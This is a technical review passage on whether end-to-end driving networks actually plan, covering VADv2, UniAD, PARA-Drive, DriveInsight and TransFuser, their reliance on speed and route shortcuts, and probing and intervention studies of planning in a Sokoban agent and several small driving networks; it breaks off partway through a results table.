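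An engineer can therefore see the options that VADv2 ranked below its choice. In one published example, the high-scoring paths include creeping forward and changing to the left lane. On NAVSIM, the fifth-ranked path averaged 87.5, close to the top path's 89.3. The small gap may mean that the network finds several good manoeuvres, or that the top five paths are often slight variations on the same manoeuvre. *Map-World* (2025) criticises VADv2 for offering only limited guarantees that its trajectories are diverse and good.

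VADv2's path scores mostly measure resemblance to human driving. Removing the term that rewards matching the human path raised the error at three seconds from 0.29 to 3.15 metres, while removing the conflict loss barely changed the error or the collision rate. A path's score can reflect the forecasts for other cars, because the road-user items carry that information. But those forecasts, like the cost maps of Zeng and colleagues, are the same for every candidate path, so VADv2 displays alternatives without doing decision-time planning in the strict sense.

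### Results up to 2026

In closed-loop tests on long routes in CARLA, VAD had a driving score of 30.3 and VADv2 had 85.1. A version of VADv2 that outputs one trajectory directly, instead of scoring a vocabulary of them, scored 74.6. About 10 of the 55 points therefore came from scoring alternatives, and the rest came from other differences between the two systems. The two versions of VADv2 were practically equal in open-loop tests, which again failed to show a difference that matters on the road.

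VADv2 scores 89.3 on NAVSIM, slightly higher than the 88.3 that Jiang and colleagues list for WoTE. Unlike VADv2, WoTE predicts a future for each candidate trajectory, and it uses lidar as well as cameras. The networks differ in too many ways for this to show that predicting these futures is useless, but a planner can evidently score well without them.

VADv2 successfully completed about half the routes on Bench2Drive, another, harder closed-loop benchmark. *TAD-E2E* (Liu, 2025) reports that leading end-to-end methods no longer performed well on a harder dataset 25 times the size of nuScenes. Some new designs, including *PRISM* (2026), still use VAD as a starting point.

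### What has no entry in the list

A list can only contain the kinds of items its designers chose. VAD's map has no entry for a stop line. The map also covers an area of 60 metres by 30, so if the car is in the middle, the map ends 30 metres ahead. A mattress on the motorway may match none of the object categories. An occupancy grid can still show it, but Elluswamy said in his 2023 talk that occupancy also has trouble with smoke or flying paper, which fill space a car can drive through.

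VADv2 partly works around the problem by giving the planner features from the front camera along with the listed items. This probably helps the driving, but the list no longer accounts for everything the planner receives. The same was true of Tesla's 2021 design, whose planned neural planner could take intermediate features as input as well as the vector space.

The lanes and objects also look more certain than they are. A box has sharp edges even if the network has misjudged the distance by a metre. With a cut-off of 0.5, a car with a confidence of 0.51 appears in full, while one with 0.49 does not appear. Tesla's lane tokens have a similar drawback, because choosing one reading of the road hides the 40% chance that the other is correct. *PRISM* similarly criticises VAD for relying on single estimates and struggling to represent uncertainty.

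Predicted paths are the items most easily mistaken for the network's own plan. In Elluswamy's 2023 demonstration, green lines showed the predicted paths of surrounding vehicles. Such forecasts require some understanding of the scene. To brake for a crossing car, he said, the system has to determine whether that car has a stop line or a red light and which lane it might turn into. But a network can forecast other vehicles' paths without having a path for its own car.

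VAD computes its forecasts before the ego query reads them, so they can't change in response to the plan. Its collision penalty also uses only the most probable path for each road user. For the oncoming car in the table, that path is straight ahead, so a planned trajectory isn't penalized for a collision that would happen if the car turned across lane A.

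## Does the car's path depend on the intermediate outputs on display?

Engineers can connect an occupancy grid, a lane map or an object list to the planner in three ways, and what a viewer can infer from seeing these outputs depends on the connection. A displayed output can be accurate without affecting the driving, and the car can drive well even when the output is wrong.

### Three wirings

In a bottleneck, the planner's only information about the scene is the intermediate output. PlanT 2.0 works this way, driving from a list of objects and a road map. So does CW-Net, whose planner must base its decisions on named concepts.

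The planner shares features with a linked output but also has other inputs. VADv2's planner, for example, uses both the queries that produce the listed lanes and cars and features from the front camera. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner may still get information about her from the camera features.

A side branch uses the same features as the planner, but the planner receives nothing from it, so engineers can switch the branch off without changing the planned path.

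Suppose the pedestrian at the junction steps off the kerb:

| Wiring | She is missing from the display | She is on the display, but the planned path runs into her |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | The planner can't respond to her | The planner made the mistake |
| Linked output | The planner may still respond to her through other features | The planner gave her too little weight, or other features misled it |
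| Side branch | Either the shared features lack her, or only the branch lost her | The shared features contain her, but the planner didn't use them properly |

A diagram of a network's connections shows which parts can influence the car's path, but not how strongly. A connection may have little effect, just as a network can receive images from a rear camera and not use them. Measuring the influence requires an intervention, such as changing an intermediate output and checking whether the path changes.

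### UniAD, a chain that ends in a planner

UniAD is the best-known linked design. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, describe a network that first turns the camera images into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features and then works through five stages:

1. **Tracking.** Each road user has a query that carries over from frame to frame. The network drops it only after its confidence has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, so a cyclist can pass behind a van without losing her query. One extra query stands for the ego vehicle.
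2. **Mapping.** Other queries find lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
3. **Motion.** The network combines both sets of queries and predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. It does the same for the ego vehicle, which already gives a coarse plan.
4. **Occupancy.** It predicts which cells are full now and which will be full over the next two seconds.
5. **Planning.** The planner takes the ego query, adds a command (left, right or straight on), gathers more information from the BEV features and outputs a three-second trajectory.

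The planner also reads the BEV features directly, so it can bypass every earlier stage. In one published scene, the tracking stage did not detect a car approaching a junction at speed until the next frame, and it missed a stationary car in both frames. The planner's attention was still high at both cars. Hu and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, and it does suggest that the features contained information about the cars that the boxes lacked. But they did not test whether removing the cars changed the path, and high attention is weak evidence that the cars influenced it.

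UniAD's training is also only partly end-to-end in the usual sense. To save memory, the team froze the image network and the layers that build the BEV features before training the planner. Planning errors therefore never adjusted those layers, so the planner uses features learned only from perception tasks.

Hu and colleagues trained versions with different sets of tasks to find out whether the stages help. A planner without any of the other stages had collisions at 0.77% of the tested moments. Adding tracking, mapping and motion lowered this to 0.72%, and also adding occupancy lowered it to 0.43%. A version with all the tasks as separate branches did worst, at 0.94%. Because these networks learned different tasks, comparing them can show whether a task is worth training, but not whether a particular box on the display affected a particular path.

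The occupancy forecast has a more direct effect, because UniAD uses it to adjust the finished path while the car drives. Software looks for a path with a low total penalty. Moving a planned position by one metre adds 1, and each occupied cell nearby adds an amount that shrinks with distance, from 1.21 at one metre to 0.27 at two metres. If four occupied cells lie one metre from a planned position, leaving the position there gives a penalty of 4 × 1.21 = 4.84. Moving it a metre farther away gives 1 + 4 × 0.27 = 2.08, so the software moves it.

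Here the path certainly depends on the predicted grid, but it is much less clear whether that improves the driving. In the original tests, the adjustment lowered the collision rate at the three-second mark from 1.39% to 1.05%. However, the cost function has no term for the edge of the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the adjustment reduced the rate of collisions with road users from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of collisions with the kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%.

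### PARA-Drive, where the branches can be switched off

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, removed parts of UniAD to see which connections its planner needed. Removing the occupancy adjustment reduced collisions from 0.40% to 0.16% under their stricter scoring. The adjustment often produced zigzag paths near several objects. When they also cut the link from mapping to motion, collisions fell to 0.13% and the average distance from the human path fell from 0.83 to 0.53 metres. Cutting the remaining links made little difference.

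In PARA-Drive, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning each read the bird's-eye-view features separately, with no links between them. While the car drives, engineers can switch off everything except the planner and the layers that feed it, which makes the system 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. The planner receives nothing from the other branches, so switching them off, or deleting every car from the displayed occupancy grid, doesn't change the planned path.

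Leaving a branch out of training has a very different effect:

| Branches trained alongside the planner | Collisions (%) | Distance from the human path (m) | Off the road (%) | Out of the lane (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, motion and occupancy | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| No mapping | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 3.03 |
| No occupancy | 0.64 | 0.82 | 4.19 | 4.43 |
| No motion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 4.05 | 4.49 |

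So the branches strongly affect the driving, but they do so during training, by shaping the features that the planner uses.

This conflicts with UniAD's result, where separate branches did worse than no branches. The networks differ in several ways, but the scoring may explain part of the conflict. Weng and colleagues found that the older scoring recorded collisions on 0.38% of the human drivers' paths. Its grid cells were half a metre wide, and its outline of the car didn't turn when the car turned. Scorers leave out the moments when the human's path registers a collision, but I still would not trust small differences on this test.

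Weng and colleagues also tried making each output the planner's main source of information. They took away the BEV features and gave the planner one replacement, either in the form that a person could look at or as the queries behind it:

| What the planner received, besides the command | Distance from the human path (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.66 | 5.88 |
| Boxes around road users | 1.10 | 0.97 |
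| The queries behind the boxes | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| The map | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| The queries behind the map | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| The occupancy grid | 3.26 | 1.85 |
| The queries behind the grid | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The queries were far more useful than the displays in every case. This is good evidence that the hidden features behind a display contain information the display leaves out.

The result for the map queries is the oddest, because a planner that relied on them rarely hit anything even though a road map contains no cars. The map queries draw on the same BEV features as everything else, so they may also contain some information about traffic. Or the test may be so easy that a planner can pass it without knowing where the other cars are. In either case, a planner can depend on the map queries without depending on what the displayed map shows.

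All these tests were open-loop. *DriveTransformer* (2025) objects that such tests can't reflect actual planning ability, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

### Removing one input at a time

In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested their network, DriveInsight, in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. Its planner receives bird's-eye-view (BEV) features from cameras and lidar, along with separate inputs for the map, obstacles, traffic lights, stop signs, speed and route. They set each input to zero in turn and measured the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions.

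| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26 |
| Detailed route, a point every metre | 20.64 | 29.03 |
| Target point, a more distant point on the route | 32.64 | 47.47 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60 |
| BEV features | 51.66 | 80.82 |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36 |
| Earlier speeds | 93.92 | 99.59 |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 | 98.43 |
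| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25 |
| Command | 96.61 | 99.11 |

The car drove almost as well without the obstacle list as with it. It may still have used information about obstacles, because the BEV features also contain it. When two inputs carry the same information, removing one may have no effect, so only removing both would show that the car needs it. The study reports no such test for obstacles. It did find that hiding random parts of the BEV features led to more collisions even when the car still had the list, so the list was not a full substitute for those features.

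Using zero to mean "no information" is also risky. A speed of zero normally means the car is standing still, and when the team fixed the speed input at 0 m/s, the car crept forward as if it were just starting to move.

Changing an input to another plausible value avoids that problem. When the team changed a green light to red in the planner's input, the car braked before the stop line. Changing either the detailed route or the target point alone had little effect, but changing both let the team steer the car, even into the wrong lane or towards the edge of the road. When they fixed the speed input at 10 m/s, the car accelerated but still avoided obstacles.

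These interventions are much better evidence than a heat map. In the same study, as measured by gradients, the planner's output was most sensitive to the map at junctions and bends, yet removing the map hardly affected the score.

DriveInsight leaves open how much a planner depends on its own network's intermediate outputs. The simulator supplied the lights, obstacles and map, so they were always correct. A planner trained on a network's error-prone outputs might learn to rely on them less.

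### Driving by the speedometer

Researchers call the ego-status shortcut the copycat problem, or the inertia problem, because the network continues the car's recent motion and makes little use of information about the road. The problem was known by 2019, when *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* listed biased data and the lack of causal modelling among the weaknesses of imitation learning.

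Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed how well such a shortcut can score. Their small network received no camera or lidar data, only 21 numbers giving the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command. Its path was on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 for VAD. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three moments out of 4,819.

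The command gave the network some help because, as is common in these tests, it came from the recording. It was "left" or "right" whenever the human driver went on to move more than two metres sideways within three seconds. The released version of the network also leaked some of the correct answers. When Weng and colleagues retrained it without the leak and scored it the same way as the others, it still came closer to the human path than UniAD and VAD did. Zhai and colleagues themselves call their network an impractical toy.

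A toy model can score so well because ordinary driving dominates the average. If the car is 45 metres from the stop line and keeps its speed of 15 m/s, it reaches the line after three seconds. A driver braking at 2.5 m/s² would cover 33.75 metres in that time, so the error is 11.25 metres. If one tested moment in 20 is like this and the shortcut is exactly right in the other 19, the average error is only 0.56 metres, even though the car runs every stop line.

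When Weng and colleagues tested only the 686 moments with a command to turn, the collision rate was 0.94% for the toy model, 0.34% for VAD and 0.15% for UniAD. So seeing the road does help avoid collisions when the car turns.

Li, Yu and colleagues then showed that a full network can rely on the same shortcut. They blanked all the camera images given to the version of VAD whose planner receives the ego status. Its scores for detecting objects and mapping lanes fell to zero, so the display would have been useless. Yet the planned path's average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the real images and halved the speed input, the distance rose to 3.19 metres.

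The cameras had some influence, since blank images raised collisions from 0.33% to 0.54% and kerb collisions from 2.47% to 3.71%. But in this version of VAD, the displayed lanes and boxes could be perfect and the planned path could still come mostly from the car's measured speed, so the display can't be assumed to show what determined the path. About 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, so training did little to make the network rely on anything else.

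Newer benchmarks reward the shortcut less, but it remains a problem. *Unified Driving Tokens* (2026) notes that NAVSIM, for example, contains fewer simple scenes such as long straight drives. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an openly released driving network, warns that a network that learns to hold its speed brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To prevent this, KE:SAI withholds the speed until the network has learned to detect objects and road areas from the images.

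A planner can also do without a labelled picture of the scene. BEV-Planner, built by Li and colleagues, learns only from recorded paths, with no labels for objects or lanes. Without ego status, it came closer to the human paths than UniAD did (0.55 metres compared with 1.03) and had fewer collisions, but it hit the kerb more than twice as often. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that compresses the camera images into a few tokens, proposes trajectories from them and scores each one for safety, comfort and efficiency. It matches or beats strong competitors on NAVSIM and on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark. The car's choice of trajectory depends directly on the scores, which are the planner's readable output.

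### Steering towards the next route point

The other common shortcut uses the route. Many networks in CARLA receive target points, which lie in the middle of the lane about 30 metres apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger trained the TransFuser network once with target points and once with simple commands such as "turn right". It completed 84% of its routes with the points and 56% with the commands.

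The points helped by correcting steering errors. When the team pushed the car out of its lane, the planned path led straight towards the nearest point, which brought the car back to the middle of the lane. But if the next point lay around a corner, the path cut the corner and crossed into the oncoming lane.

TransFuser also outputs a map of the road from a side branch. In one of these failures, the map was quite accurate but the planned path did not match it, so a passenger looking at the map would have had no warning.

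The accurate map also helped locate the fault. The branch could draw the road only if the shared features contained information about it, so that information was probably being lost between the features and the planner. TransFuser averaged its whole grid of features into one list of numbers before planning, which made it hard to tell where anything was. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with an attention step that keeps positions. Route completion rose to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects such as poles fell by about half.

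*LEAD* (2025) reports that stronger scene representations alone don't remove the bias. One cause is that many networks receive the target point too late for it to interact properly with what the cameras show. KE:SAI first trains its planner without target points, then includes them in only 25% of the examples. With the same amount of computation, this worked better than supplying the points from the start.

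### The picture on a production car's screen

Tesla's cars show the driver a picture of nearby vehicles and lanes. Tesla has not said whether the driving network produces that picture, or how the two are connected.

Elluswamy's talks show only that the driving network can produce occupancy, traffic lights and other readable outputs on request. The car's screen could show outputs like these or those of a separate perception network running alongside. His remark that only the control actions matter in the car suggests that the readable outputs are a side branch, but he wasn't describing the screen.

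Watching the screen can't show whether the car's path depends on the displayed objects. If the car stops for a pedestrian who never appears on the screen, the stop didn't require a drawn pedestrian. The screen and the steering could still share a network, though, because display software may leave out objects with low confidence. The car also may not yield to a pedestrian who does appear. Tesla could test whether the path depends on the displayed objects by changing them inside the system and checking whether the steering or braking changes.

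Openpilot's code is public, so anyone can trace what the screen draws. Waymo's explicit objects and road elements can affect the driving through its safety checks, but a passenger can't tell from that which of them appear on the screen.

### Why engineers keep outputs that the planner doesn't use

The best argument for a side branch is that training it improves the features it shares with the planner, as the PARA-Drive results show. Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit on turns, where BEV-Planner's collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% when they also trained it to draw a map. On straight roads the rate rose from 0.40% to 0.91%, so an extra task can also make planning worse.

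Weng and colleagues suggest also running side branches at a reduced rate while the car drives, as safety checks. If such a check can veto a path, the branch affects the driving even though the planner doesn't use its output.

Some outputs are more useful when the driving does depend on them. The expert driver that TransFuser copied chose among four speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), but the network output a single trajectory, often at a speed in between. It slowed down at green lights, apparently because they might turn red. Jaeger and colleagues had the network give a probability for each speed and used the weighted average as the car's target speed. If the network gives 29 km/h a probability of 60% and stopping 40%, the car aims for 17.4 km/h. An engineer can see from the probabilities that this moderate speed is a compromise between going and stopping.

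## Can a plan be read from the hidden layers?

The most complete example of a plan read from a network's activations comes from an agent playing Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. Bush and colleagues decoded the moves the agent was going to make, watched the plan form, and then altered the plan so that the agent took a different route. Researchers have since used the same methods on driving networks, but without one important step.

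### An agent that plays better after a pause

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of network. Its layers keep grids of activations laid out like the board, and information goes through them several times before each move, with each pass called a "tick". After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. I2A, a network with a built-in component for simulating the future, solved 84%.

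Guez and colleagues judged planning by the agent's behaviour. One test was whether the agent could use extra time. When they forced it to stand still for a few steps at the start, its results on harder levels improved by about 5%. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Perhaps it should not in a puzzle game, but the mechanism matters more in driving because simple rules can fail in rare situations.

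### Reading the next moves

Bush and colleagues trained a version with three layers, three ticks per move and 32 activations per square in each layer. They then probed for two facts about every square: whether the agent would step onto it again, and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it, and which way. The possible answers to each were up, down, left, right and never. The right answers are known only once the agent has finished the level, so a probe that gets them right early on is predicting the agent's behaviour.

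For each possible answer, the linear probe multiplies each of a square's 32 activations by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. It picks the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, the probe needs only 160 weights. A probe this simple can't compute a route around walls, so if it outputs one, the network has probably already computed most of it.

A probe may do well on the hidden layers partly because some of the answer is obvious from the board. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, where seven numbers per square record whether it holds a wall, a box, a target and so on. They scored the probes by macro F1 instead of accuracy, because if nine squares in ten are "never", a probe that always answers "never" is 90% accurate but useless. The F1 score for an answer is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with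 that answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all the answers.

For box pushes, probes on the second layer had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions. The raw-board probe scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the probes also took the eight neighbouring squares as input, the raw-board scores rose to about 0.4, still far below the 0.93 or more from the activations.

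The agent seems to store its plan by place rather than by time. The same method ruled out a plan stored as a timetable, with one entry for the agent's next action, one for the action after that, and so on. Probes for these entries did only slightly better than probes of the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights. In a driving network, a probe that predicts only where the car will be in three seconds might therefore miss a plan stored as a route.

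*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the Sokoban plan directly from individual channels of the network, without a probe. This makes it much less likely that the plan is an artifact of probing.

### Watching the plan form

The decoded plan grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the plan first routed a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the way to another box, but a few ticks later it used a longer route. In other levels, the plan assigned two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it.

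These revisions are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which decision-time planning requires. They are also the weakest part of the case, because the researchers chose and interpreted the examples. Two measurements support them, one of which comes from making the agent stand still for five steps. This gave it 15 extra ticks, during which the decoded plan became a better and better prediction of what the agent went on to do.

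The other measurement used levels in which the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting. To solve that many, it needed two steps of waiting when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. A longer corridor would take more time if the agent searched along it, but not if the agent followed a rule that reacts to the pattern at the entrance.

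### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan affects the agent's behavior by altering it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short path or a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short path, and added its weights for a direction to the activations of the first square on the long path. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long path. They did the same with the route of a box in another 200 levels. As a control, they repeated both experiments with random weights of similar size.

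| Layer altered | Agent's path, probe weights (%) | Agent's path, random weights (%) | Box's route, probe weights (%) | Box's route, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, presumably because some random changes to the squares on the short path were enough to make the agent avoid it. The results also varied widely between sets of random weights. Without the control, the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer would look much more impressive than it is. The third layer's results are very hard to explain unless the agent uses the plan.

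Changing the agent's plan can improve its play as well as worsen it. Another test used 200 trap levels that the agent never solved without waiting. Writing the right piece of plan into its activations let it solve many of them without waiting, though this did not work at every layer.

### How a probe can mislead

A probe may find information that the network never uses, and one reason is that earlier processing can leave it behind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, calls such information "leftover". A driving network might carry the colour of the car ahead through every layer only because nothing in training removed it.

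A probe can even rely mostly on information that doesn't affect the network's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures whether a direction (a particular pattern of change across the activations) affects the output. Researchers take the direction's value from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and record how much the output changes. The paper calls a direction "dead weight" if the probe gives it a large weight but the output hardly changes. For example, suppose steering depends on activation A, which is slightly noisy, while activation B holds a cleaner copy of the same quantity but is used only by a display. A probe for the car's path will rely mostly on B, because B predicts the path better. The probe will be very accurate, but changing B will not affect the steering.

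Even if the network uses the information, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for changing it, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains for language models. Suppose activation A contains the plan plus some interference from glare, and activation B contains only the glare. A probe reads the plan best by subtracting B from A. But when the plan changes, only A changes. Adding the probe's weights to the activations raises A but also lowers B, which changes the network's estimate of the glare. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores its plan.

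*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a weak probe can beat chance without its direction affecting the model's behaviour. In one language model, a probe scored 0.632, clearly better than chance, but removing its direction did not change behaviour. Removing the direction of a probe that scored 0.710 in another model had no effect either. Removing the direction of one that scored 0.778 did change behaviour, by 4.8 percentage points. These are only three cases, so the numbers may not apply to other networks.

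Any push of the same size might still have had the same effect. Pushing in random directions tests for this and takes little compute. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), also about language models, pushing activations along a learned direction for correctness changed the error rate by 9.1 percentage points over the range tested. Random directions changed it by 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3 points.

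### Three networks that drive from lists

Jeon and colleagues applied these methods to driving, using three networks. The first was trained by behaviour cloning, or copying recorded drivers, and outputs the car's next small movement and change of heading. The second also outputs driving actions, but was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the trajectories of many vehicles at once. SMART has no ego vehicle, so the researchers picked one vehicle as the ego and treated its nearest neighbour as the other car.

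None of these networks receives camera images. The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning networks receive the ego vehicle's speed, size and goal position, data on up to 127 other vehicles, and the nearest 200 points of the road map. They are small, with 1.4 million and 1.2 million weights. They are not strictly end-to-end driving networks, because perception happens before they run. They are closer to a learned planner in a modular pipeline. The recordings came from Waymo's public dataset, and the team left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because its simulator could not handle them.

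In simulation, the behaviour-cloning network left the road in 35% of new cases after training on 100 scenes and in about 7% after 10,000. Going up to 80,000 scenes brought hardly any further improvement. The reinforcement-learning network left the road in 3.4% of new cases after 10,000 scenes.

The probes divide the surroundings into an 8 × 8 grid and pick the cell where a vehicle will be one, two, three or four seconds later. The grid reaches 50 metres in each direction, so each cell is 12.5 metres wide. This is very coarse. A car at 15 m/s crosses about one cell per second, and a cell is wide enough for three lanes. At the stop line from the beginning, 45 metres ahead, the grid could hardly distinguish a car that brakes from one that drives on:

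| Seconds ahead | Braking for the line | Holding 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.75 m, second cell | 15 m, second cell |
| 2 | 25 m, border of second and third cells | 30 m, third cell |
| 3 | 33.75 m, third cell | 45 m, fourth cell |
| 4 | 40 m, fourth cell | 60 m, off the grid |

The sideways direction has a different problem, because an even number of cells centred on the car puts a cell border straight ahead of the car. A drift of a few centimetres from right to left can change the cell, while a move from one metre left to 4.5 metres left, in the next lane, does not.

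### The car's own path

The probes read the ego vehicle's future cell fairly well. For behaviour cloning, the macro F1 was above 50%, which is good for a choice among 64 cells. The more informative number is the gain over a probe trained on the raw input. The table gives this gain in percentage points of F1, for the networks trained on the most data:

| Seconds ahead | Ego path, behaviour cloning | Ego path, reinforcement learning | Other vehicles, behaviour cloning | Other vehicles, reinforcement learning |
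|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 28.9 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 31.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 27.7 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

Both networks seem to have a plan that meets the definition of decodable. The gain is still large four seconds ahead, even though the networks output only the next movement.

However, the raw-input probe may be too weak a baseline. It can only weigh and add the inputs, and working out a future position often takes multiplication. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s and the goal lies 30 degrees to the left. If the car drives straight towards the goal, it will be 17.3 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left after two seconds. Calculating this requires multiplying the speed by the direction of the goal. A linear probe on the raw input can't do that, but the first layers of a network can, as one of many ways they combine the inputs. A probe on the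 activations would then predict the position much better, even though the network had only combined facts about the present. A small nonlinear network trained on the raw input would be a fairer comparison, and so would a probe on an untrained copy of the driving network.

This concern is smaller in Sokoban because finding a route around walls and boxes takes many steps. A probe could compute little of the route with one or two multiplications.

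Jeon and colleagues say that models learn stronger planning representations with more data. But for behaviour cloning, the gain over the raw input was already 16.5 to 24.3 points after 500 scenes, and at longer horizons it was somewhat smaller after 80,000, even though the driving had improved a lot. Either the network improved in ways that don't involve its own path, or its path became more precise within the large cells, which the probe can't detect. An earlier workshop paper by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, points to the first explanation. It found that progress towards the goal levelled off after about 1,000 scenes, while collisions kept falling up to 10,000.

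Extra data shifted the best place to read the car's near-future path towards the later layers. With 80,000 scenes, the later layer gave a better reading of the car's position one second ahead, by 1.9 points, but the earlier layer was still better for four seconds ahead, by 1.4 points. These results show no sign of a plan that improves steadily as it moves through the network, the way the Sokoban plan improved from tick to tick.

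Turns would be the most interesting cases, because the car can't just carry on as before. For the behaviour-cloning network, the gain in accuracy one second ahead was only 5 points on turns, compared with 15 on straight drives, so the network may hold less of a plan than its average gain suggests. For the reinforcement-learning network, the gain was 34 points on turns and 7 on straight drives.

### Other cars

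The probes found much less information about where other vehicles would go. For behaviour cloning, the F1 score stayed below 10%, and the gain over the raw input peaked at 10,000 scenes and then fell. For reinforcement learning with the most data, a probe predicting four seconds ahead did slightly worse on the activations than on the raw input. SMART lost less of this information at longer horizons, as expected of a network whose only task is to predict trajectories.

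A driver doesn't need to predict every car in view, so a low average could be harmless if the network tracked the few that matter. Jeon and colleagues checked this by comparing the probe's advantage for each vehicle with that vehicle's distance from the ego vehicle one second later. With little data, the two were hardly related. With 10,000 or more scenes, the advantage was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close, but it was similar whether those vehicles were approaching or moving away. So the networks had learned to disregard distant traffic but not to pick out the cars that might hit the ego vehicle.

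### Emptier roads and late warnings

Jeon and colleagues then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 recorded scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, both the behaviour-cloning and the reinforcement-learning networks left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should be easier with fewer cars around. Performance fell less for networks trained on more data.

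The researchers conclude that the networks depend partly on other vehicles in a spurious way, and they attribute this to training data in which the roads are rarely empty. That is probably part of the reason. But other cars also help show where the lanes run, which is why a person driving in fog follows the tail lights ahead. A network that does this is using a meaningful correlation, though it has trouble when the road is empty.

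In one example, the researchers decoded the path while the car drove. Alone on the road, the car crashed after about four seconds, and after that the decoded path no longer led to the goal. In traffic, the car crashed later, but the decoded path still led to the goal and the car recovered. The researchers chose this example from the scenes with the biggest difference in performance, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

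The researchers also used crashes in simulation to study anticipation. For each grid cell, they compared the probe's probability of another vehicle shortly before a collision with the average over whole drives. If a network anticipates a crash, the probability around the dangerous vehicle should rise early. In the behaviour-cloning network, the signal was weak and scattered four, three and two seconds before the collision, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second (ten steps). The reinforcement-learning network crashed much less often but showed a similar pattern.

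Braking one second before a collision is usually too late to prevent it. A car travelling at 15 m/s is then 15 metres from a stationary obstacle but needs 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², as the Tesla did before the spinning car hit the barrier.

The sample contains only crashes, though, so it leaves out any cases where a network detected a dangerous car three seconds in advance and avoided it. Testing whether early signals go with avoided crashes would require a set of near misses. We can use the result to see how anticipation failed in these crashes, but not to estimate how often it fails.

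### Changing the forecast for another car

The last experiment was the intervention on another vehicle's features, which often moved the ego vehicle's decoded path. An early layer describes each vehicle with 128 activations, *g*. The researchers take the probe's weights *w* for the cell where they want the vehicle to be, average them over the future moments, scale the average by a strength *α* and add it:

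*g*′ = *g* + *α* × (average of *w*)

In a simplified example, the vehicle has two activations, (0.3, 0.7). The probe's weights for the chosen cell are (0.4, 0.2) at one second and (0.6, 0) at two seconds, so their average is (0.5, 0.1). With a strength of 2, the researchers add twice this average, (1.0, 0.2), and the activations become (1.3, 0.9). The rest of the network then runs as usual. The researchers don't change the ego vehicle's activations directly, but those can still change because later layers combine information from all the vehicles. A second probe reads the ego path from a later layer.

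In "adaptiveness" cases, the team changed the other vehicle's forecast so that a sensible driver would change lane, slow down or speed up, for example by moving it into the ego vehicle's way. In "recovery" cases, they replaced a wrong forecast with the right one and checked whether the ego vehicle's path improved.

| Successful changes to the decoded ego path | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning | SMART |
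|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | 28 of 43 | 32 of 53 | 33 of 51 |
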